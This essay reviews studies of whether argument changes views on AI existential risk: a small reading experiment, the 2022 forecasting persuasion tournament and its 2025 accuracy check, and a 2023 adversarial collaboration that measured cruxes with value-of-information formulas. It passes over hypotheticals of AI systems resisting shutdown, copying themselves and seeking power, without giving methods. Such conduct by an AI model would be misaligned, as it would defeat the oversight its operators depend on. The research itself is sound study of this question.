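The control group read a Wired article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. Respondents became slightly more worried after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the different readings had similar effects. Field takes this as evidence that experts have robust worldviews, and suggests that people may be defensive.

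The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per reading. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a test will detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, is about

2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the smallest detectable difference is 1.0 on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after removes some of the noise. If those answers had a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the smallest detectable difference would fall to about 0.6.

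In experiments on the public, op-eds and headlines shifted answers by 7% or 8% of the scale, which would be about 0.3 points on Field's scale. Field's experiment would usually have missed an effect of that size, so researchers could be as persuadable as anyone else. A reliable test would need about 100 people assigned to each reading and a more neutral control than an article about malicious uses of AI, which might itself make readers more worried.

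Respondents in the experiment found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it did not clearly change their beliefs more than the others did, which is another reason to distinguish liking a text from being persuaded by it. Some respondents again complained about speculation. One objected that the reading drew conclusions by naively extending a trend on a graph, and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

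### Evidence since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated Gates's interviews with a comparison group. The closest successor was Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to recruit experienced machine-learning professionals into safety research until it closed in 2025 for lack of funding. It held one-on-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and reported that 78% said their first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That is a good result for recruiting, but people who agree to such a call are probably interested already, and they can become more involved without changing their estimate of the risk.

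A much larger survey suggests that few AI researchers worry most about existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk, 4% named alignment or control, and 11% named malicious use. Researchers who named another concern may still take existential risk seriously. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could worry more about misuse, which is already happening.

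O'Donovan and colleagues also criticize the habit of blaming the public's mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, an explanation they say social research has shown to be flawed. The unfamiliarity hypothesis explains AI researchers' skepticism in much the same way. People worried about AI risk who accept this hypothesis may be tempted to keep explaining their case when they might learn more by asking researchers why they reject it.

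Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains why some researchers are not concerned about AI risk. In 2022, many had not heard of alignment, and about half of those accepted the argument when someone explained it. But unfamiliarity cannot explain disagreement among people who have studied both sides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, for example, concerned and skeptical participants still disagreed after about 80 hours of engagement.

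## A four-month tournament that paid forecasters to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risk in general. They argued in writing, in teams, and could earn money by persuading each other, but few of them changed their minds. The tournament came close to testing whether skeptics mainly lacked exposure to the arguments. If they had, months of discussion with concerned experts should have moved them.

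### Who took part and what they did

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the superforecasters, ran the project with the economist Ezra Karger and others. Their call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said teams would write explanations meant to move other people's views in the right direction. The organizers also wrote to university departments, research labs and groups that work on existential risk. Hundreds of people applied, and two analysts independently rated their expertise from their publications and work history.

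The Forecasting Research Institute's full report counts 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. A later post by the institute reverses the two totals, but this must be a mistake, because the post's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems, so the experts were probably more worried at the start than their colleagues who did not apply.

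Karger describes the four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. People joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone discussed and revised again.
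4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise a last time.

Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and by Karger's estimate they wrote more than five million words. Of the 59 questions, everyone answered those about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024.

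### How to reward a forecast about 2100

Ordinary forecasting tournaments pay people for forecasts that turn out to be right. Tetlock and colleagues concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this works badly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. For questions about years after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organizers could compare those predictions with the two groups' actual forecasts as soon as the tournament ended.

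Suppose Alice puts the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 10%. She guesses that the median superforecaster will say 0.5% and the median expert 4%. The actual medians are 0.38% and 3%, so she scores well. Bob puts the chance at 1% and assumes that both groups agree with him, so he scores worse.

The method should encourage careful thought because, if the people in a group are working hard to find the right answer, a good way to predict their answers is to work out the right one yourself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for this. Using questions whose answers could be checked, they randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and paid others for accuracy about real outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than a control group that had neither incentive.

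That experiment could not include questions like extinction by 2100. In the example, Alice would also have received the same score if her own forecast had been 0.01% or 90%, because only her predictions about other people count. The method therefore cannot reward her for being right when both groups are wrong.

The organizers also offered prizes for good written explanations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they explored bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted others' forecasts well. Requiring both makes some sense, because a bonus for persuasion alone would pay a skilled debater for misleading everyone. The second condition at least favors debaters who understand the other side.

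### What they predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, so a few surviving villages would not prevent it. These were the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
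| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.5% | 6.8 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

(For a single risk, "experts" means specialists in that risk. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions.)

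The institute reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants and despite the financial incentives. In Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's model, exchanging probability estimates is enough to bring people to agreement. These forecasters exchanged reasons as well, yet the two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of about eight.

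Both groups rated AI the most likely single cause of extinction, and in percentage points they disagreed about it more than about any other risk. As a ratio, however, their disagreement about extinction from nuclear war was nearly as large. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a broader disagreement about how fragile civilization is, which an argument about AI alignment would not address.

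The two groups did agree almost exactly on the risks from asteroids and other natural causes, for which the historical record gives a base rate.

Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe short of extinction, and AI a 2.13% chance. They considered AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, possibly because a hostile AI could hunt down survivors. Their extinction estimates for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to less than 0.5%, but they gave 1% for extinction from any cause. Medians of separate questions do not have to add up, and the forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but forecasts this small are probably also rough.

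Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the risks as odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less. But if it affected experts and superforecasters by different amounts, part of the gap between them comes from the format.

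The two groups agreed more about what to do. In surveys before and after the tournament, both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% can reasonably give AI the most resources if she thinks the problem is neglected.

### What they disagreed about

Much of the teams' discussion of extinction was about the logistics of killing everyone, according to the written summaries collected by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters and others with low estimates pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. One team compared such people to raccoons, which it said an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat. Those with high estimates replied that an AI could develop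 weapons nobody has thought of, or wipe people out as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting.

This argument cannot explain the whole gap. Remote villages make extinction less likely, but they hardly change the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the experts' median forecast for such a catastrophe was still almost six times the superforecasters'.

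The groups also disagreed about how fast AI would develop, but they were much further apart on whether it would transform the economy. The median expert expected advanced AI by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. For an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers, their dates were 2038 and 2050. AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters saw a 2–3% chance. Many superforecasters apparently expected AI to become impressive but to change the world slowly, under regulation.

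A survey after the tournament separated beliefs about timing from beliefs about danger. Participants estimated the risk of extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
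| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row differs from the main results because only some participants answered the survey.)

Even when the questions assumed AGI, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement was about what happens once such systems exist. The gap was narrower for 2200, which suggests that some superforecasters doubted that the danger would come soon more than that it was real. Only 23 AI experts answered the two questions that assumed AGI, and those questions did not exactly match the others because they asked about extinction without specifying the cause.

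### Too little discussion of AI

Scott Alexander, who put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 33%, found the result awkward. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction. He says even a smart person probably couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions.

He relies heavily on Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organizers asked people to work on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to do more, which left McCluskey little time for the few that mattered most to the dispute. He helped one person who was mystified by how an AI could understand cause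 and effect, pointing them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation. But McCluskey guessed that this person had other doubts that never came up.

Other participants describe similar problems in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalls spending about 90 minutes on one early forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant had never seen a written comment thread work as well as a conversation. Dropout was also high, reportedly 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts. The final medians include 30 of the 32 AI experts, so some of those forecasts may come from people who left before they had argued much with the other side.

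These accounts come from a few people who chose to comment, and McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament. Still, they make it hard to treat the result as a fair test of how much argument can change minds. But judging by the institute's adversarial collaboration, more time might not have helped much.

### Weak incentives

Another explanation is that the prizes did not reward accurate forecasts of extinction. Nobody could collect a prize afterward, and a forecaster who cares about her reputation might prefer a low number, since people will be around to judge her only if humanity survives. Alexander doubts that this had much effect. Most of the rewards were for other things, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of nearer events, and he thought the participants knew that survival would be very weak evidence for a forecast of 0.4% over one of 3%.

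He is probably right that the incentives did not push people toward low numbers, but they also gave people little reason to change their numbers. They may have led people to understand their opponents without agreeing with them. Under reciprocal scoring, a superforecaster could learn why the experts said 3%, predict that figure perfectly, earn a high score and leave her own forecast at 0.38%.

Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%, far below the median of 3% for all experts. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the future, this is a reason to trust the skeptics' low estimates.

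But that top fifth of experts was only five people. The institute also found that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while both groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Many superforecasters know one another and have discussed forecasts for years, which gave them an advantage unrelated to AI. People with low estimates also tend to guess low for everyone else, which helps when half the target answers are very low.

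### Whether the failure counts against the concerned

A skeptic can argue that superforecasters are unusually good at weighing evidence, so a sound case for AI risk would have persuaded them. The strength of this argument depends on how likely they were to reject a sound case. Suppose there was a 60% chance they would remain unpersuaded if a catastrophe really is coming, and a 90% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2/3, which would lower an expert's estimate of 12% to about 8%.

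The less time people had to discuss AI, the closer those two percentages should be, and the weaker the failure is as evidence. If the superforecasters were 88% likely to keep their views in one case and 90% in the other, the expert's 12% would hardly change.

The superforecasters also failed to persuade the experts. If their reasons for being less worried were sound, people who study AI for a living should have recognized that, so the same reasoning counts against the skeptics. The two failures may not be equally strong evidence, though, because many of the experts had chosen to work on existential risk, and someone whose career depends on a danger may be slow to accept that it is small.

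After considering what the participants believed, Alexander lowered his estimate from 33% to 20–25%, cutting the odds by between a third and a half. The forecasts moved him more than the arguments, which he found familiar and weak. He also pointed out that the participants had themselves refused to defer to each other.

Other people have used the forecasts. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats them as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, though it warns that they are not necessarily correct. The first chance to test the forecasters came two years later.

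### The 2025 accuracy check

In September 2025, the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the 38 questions that had been settled by the middle of that year. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

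| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. These results are far from independent, since language models improving faster than expected could explain them all. A likelihood ratio between 2 and 4 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress, about what any one question gives, is therefore more reasonable than the ratio of about 65 from multiplying all four, which assumes independence.

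Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median climate expert 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. A skeptic could say that specialists tend to be too optimistic about their own technology, and that AI happened to be a case where the more optimistic forecasts were closer to the truth.

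Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant differences. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But the average participant failed to beat two simple methods: assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

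The institute then checked whether the people who had forecast the near future well gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters had much the same range of views about extinction, so trusting the best forecasters does not settle the dispute.

This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters on AI risk because of their track records. They were no more accurate than the experts on these questions overall, and less accurate on the ones about AI. The experts could still be wrong about extinction, since a person can predict test scores well and misjudge what a powerful system would do or how governments would respond. The lack of a correlation is also limited evidence, because 38 questions, few of them about AI, give a noisy measure of anyone's skill.

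More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, and if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Even if he has, most of the disagreement about extinction would remain. Superforecasters said in the survey after the tournament that becoming certain AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their median forecast of extinction by 2100 only to 1%.

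## Looking for the questions that would change each side's mind

The organizers of the 2022 tournament chose its questions themselves, and many had little to do with why people disagreed about AI. A more direct approach is to ask both sides what would change their minds and discuss that. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in the spring of 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply. They came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might change minds, but the participants' own forecasts implied that the best shared question would close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides.

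### Cruxes and double crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's credence in the disputed claim. Suppose Alice thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, mainly because she expects advanced systems to resist being switched off. If learning that they don't resist would greatly lower her estimate, then whether they resist is a crux for her. She may also find the speed of AI progress interesting, but it isn't a crux if the answer wouldn't change her estimate.

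Double crux is a conversational method taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Two people look for a shared crux, a belief that would change each person's mind if they changed their view of it. Alice and Bob first agree on exactly what they disagree about. Each then lists the beliefs that would change their own mind if false, and they compare lists. Suppose Bob is relaxed about AI because he thinks systems will accept being switched off, and would worry if they didn't, while Alice is worried because she thinks they will resist, and would relax if they didn't. They have found a double crux, and can argue about shutdown instead of catastrophe. If they can't settle that either, they look for a crux beneath it, and continue until they reach something they can check.

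In an ordinary debate, people offer whatever reasons they think will persuade the other side or the audience. Those may not be the reasons they hold their view, so refuting them may not change their minds. Double crux avoids this, but it works best when a view depends on one or two beliefs. Someone with six independent reasons for skepticism should become only slightly less skeptical if one is refuted. The method also assumes that people know what would change their minds.

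When people hold their views as probabilities, how much a crux matters also depends on how likely each answer is. Nearly everyone would worry more if an AI killed a million people next year, but someone who thinks this almost impossible expects to learn little by waiting. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call such events red flags and reserve "crux" for questions whose answers would change people's estimates most on average, weighted by the chance of each answer. The report describes the institute's 2023 project, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

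### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. The institute recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

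Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or an annual economy under $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The institute turned the most promising ideas into 33 forecasting questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and four others that they studied for about an hour.

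The project largely addressed the complaint that the tournament had left too little time for AI. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The institute also asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned participants had less to read and no similar sessions with skeptics. The project is therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades skeptics than of whether the skeptics' case persuades the concerned.

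### How far people moved

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics before | Skeptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, or by about 20%. It shrank much less in log-odds, a scale on which doubling the odds counts the same wherever a person starts:

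before: ln(0.333 / 0.0010) = 5.81

after: ln(0.25 / 0.0012) = 5.34

The median concerned participant began with odds of catastrophe 333 times the median skeptic's and ended with odds 208 times as high. Measured in log odds, the gap between them fell by about 8%.

Most of this convergence came from the concerned participants, six of whom lowered their estimates while none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' mean estimate fell, so whether they became slightly more or slightly less worried depends on which average is used.

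The debate may not have caused much of the movement among the concerned either. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six who lowered their estimates gave this growing concern as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, citing a shift in public awareness and a warning signed by leading figures in the field. Another went from 25% to 20%, as far as the group's median moved. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often species went extinct after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

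The effects of discussion and of outside events are hard to separate here. The third person who cited policy described thinking more deeply about regulation, and the skeptics had argued throughout that society would respond to the danger. The project had no comparison group of concerned people who didn't take part, so nobody can say how far the 11 would have moved that spring anyway.

As in the tournament, the two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant put the probability at 32% and the median skeptic at 1%. The ratio between their odds was smaller, at about 47, but still very large.

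One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary would have interpreted the outcome quite differently if the superforecasters had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%. The median skeptic would have had to multiply her odds by 10 or 20 to get there, but she raised them by only a fifth.

### Measuring how much a question matters

To compare possible cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues needed to measure the size of a change in credence. They chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For a change from q to p, it is

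D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the improvement in score a forecaster should expect from switching from q to p, if p is right and the scoring rule is logarithmic.

Let U be the catastrophe and C the event that might be a crux. P(U|C) is the person's credence in catastrophe if C happens. The value of information is the average size of the change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

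VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, this reproduces the values that Rosenberg and colleagues print for their examples. In one of these, a concerned person starts at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will drop to 6.2%. Her two possible estimates must average out to 25%, so the other one has to be

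(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 = 29.7%

The value of information is then

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.244 for her, the most any question could have, so the crux is worth about 5% of the maximum. That was typical of the best question for a concerned participant, while the best question for the median skeptic was worth about 10%.

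These shares sound smaller than they are because the logarithmic measure gives small changes very little weight. The person in the example has a 20% chance of lowering her forecast by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of raising it by 4.7, so she expects to move it by about 7.5 points. The crystal ball would move it by 37.5 points on average, so measured in points, her crux is worth a fifth of the crystal ball. However, the value given for each participant's best question is the highest of more than 30 rough estimates, and the highest of many such estimates is usually too high.

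### What each side would want to know

These are some of the median forecasts. Without any condition, the medians for catastrophe were about 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find dangerous capabilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
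| Major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters nearly certain that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| International pause in AI development of six months or more | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

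Six questions, including some on popular topics, had no value of information for the median person on either side. One was about US economic growth, and another was about whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, or thought that 4% growth would not be very surprising. A long argument about AI's effect on the economy could therefore give neither side a reason to change its estimate of the risk.

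Questions about alignment mattered most to the concerned group. A theoretical solution that experts accepted would bring their median estimate to 2% but would not change the skeptics' median. The skeptics cared more about whether AI would acquire the means to kill everyone, and about real cases of AI seeking power. For each side, the single most informative question was whether respected people in its own camp would change their minds. The two sides' top five questions did not overlap, which is a problem for double crux because the method depends on finding a question that would change both sides' minds.

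That result depends partly on the measure. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by their median value of information, which is always tiny for someone whose initial forecast is near zero. If we instead rank the skeptics' questions by their share of the maximum possible value, the question about dangerous capabilities comes second. It was also among the top five for the concerned group.

### The best shared crux

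The question about dangerous capabilities is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. METR, which was called ARC Evals at the time, is an organization that tests AI systems.

To find out whether a question would bring two people together, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, the value of discrimination. It starts from what each person would gain, in expected score, by switching to the other's view if the other is right. Adding the two gains gives the divergence between credences p and q:

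J(p, q) = D(p, q) + D(q, p)

The value of discrimination is the expected fall in this divergence once the pair know the answer:

VOD = J(now) − [w × J(if C) + (1 − w) × J(if not C)]

Here w is the pair's combined probability for C, which comes from the geometric mean of their odds. With these definitions, the published percentages come out right to within rounding. Their main example is a skeptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael, who were the median pair on this question:

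| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If testers find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. The expected divergence is therefore 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5% less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this 5% reduction to the gap in points and say it would fall from 22.7 to 21.5. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7, so Blake and Yael should expect to end up only about one point closer.

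Blake and Yael would move in the same direction, and they would end up further apart if testers found the capabilities. The expected convergence comes entirely from the more likely case, in which testers find nothing and Yael becomes somewhat less worried. Even then she would still be at 19.4%, because seven years without such a finding would leave another seventy before 2100.

The median skeptic was more open to persuasion than Blake. A positive finding would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but she gave that finding only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the expected convergence. If the finding were positive, the effect would be much larger than 5%. The gap between her and the median concerned participant would shrink by less than a percentage point if the latter stayed at 25%, but the ratio of their odds would fall from 333 to 33.

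This question was still the strongest shared crux. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

People could still argue about what a positive finding meant. One skeptic pointed out that the capabilities might be barely present, and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some of the concerned group thought it would be mildly good news, because it would show that testing works. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong thought one of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialized hardware, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

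Other questions would probably increase disagreement. The strongest was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who started at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, would keep the same estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the most likely result was that Riley would become more worried and the gap would grow.

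### Why one question cannot close a large gap

Part of the explanation is that people cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their credence on average. For a skeptic at 0.1%, this means that

(chance of rising to 1% or more) × 1% ≤ 0.1%

so she can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. The same reasoning gives her at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 20%, where the concerned ended up. No question, however well chosen, can make her expect to be persuaded.

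The concerned have more room to change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could think there is a 50% chance that the answer to a question would lower her estimate to 1%, but only if the other answer would raise it to 49%, much further from the skeptics.

A nearly perfect shared crux is still possible. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their whole disagreement is about whether the transformation will happen by 2030, so it will be almost gone by then.

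The institute argues that if people who disagree a lot had a question like this, they would already disagree less. That doesn't strictly follow, since Alice and Bob disagree a lot and have such a question. But evidence about the next few years is easier to collect than evidence about 2100, so two people whose dispute was really about the near future would have a good chance of narrowing it by talking. People who still disagree a lot after weeks of discussion probably disagree about something that no event before 2030 will settle. In this project, much of the disagreement was about what AI would do decades later.

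Answering several questions could narrow the gap more than answering one. If the answers to ten independent questions each removed 5% of the remaining gap, about 40% of the original gap would disappear (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The real questions are not independent, since an AI that can copy itself can probably also do many of the other things on the list. The institute did not ask how people would respond to combinations of events, so nobody knows how far the two sides would converge after several of them.

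### Whether people know their own cruxes

All these calculations assume that people can predict how they would react, and evidence from the project gives reason to doubt this. One question was about two separate disasters in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, which is lower than their starting estimate. One of them said 90% and another 6%.

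What the concerned said about policy also fits poorly with how their estimates changed. They often expected particular policies to make little difference, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of attention from governments and the public. A broad change in attitudes may be more reassuring than any single law, so this is not quite a contradiction. Still, someone relying on their stated cruxes would have missed the most common reason they gave for changing their minds.

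The forecasts could also make the two sides look further apart than they are. When imagining an AI resisting shutdown, a skeptic may picture a trivial case that only technically counts, while a concerned person may picture a system that holds off a government. They report different updates, but might make the same one if they saw the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* package contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so anyone who asks the participants again after 2030 can compare what they predicted with what they came to believe.

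### Adversarial collaboration in science

Scientists have used adversarial collaboration for longer, usually when two teams have published conflicting results. The teams agree on a study in advance, run it together and publish whatever they find. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to trading critical articles.

Adversarial collaboration seems to change minds only some of the time. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted all 87 people involved in 18 such projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. About 10 of the 29 (34%) said they had updated their views, 7 (24%) said they had not, and 12 (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

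One scientist who changed their mind found that a choice in their own team's analysis had partly caused the conflict with the rival model. Another, whose side the data had supported, saw no need to change and thought the other team had been slow to do so. A third said that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider."

These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and the worst disputes seem most likely to be abandoned. Three of the 29 had been neutral arbiters. Tetlock worked on both this survey and the AI project, and has long argued for adversarial collaboration.

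Whether the AI participants look more or less flexible than the scientists depends on what one counts. Of the 22 AI participants, 15 changed their estimate for some reason other than a typing error, and 11 of those moved toward the other side. But people who give probabilities can record tiny changes that a scientist might not mention in a survey. By the end, the scientists also had new data that they had agreed beforehand would be relevant, while the AI participants mostly had each other's arguments and forecasts, and some outside news.

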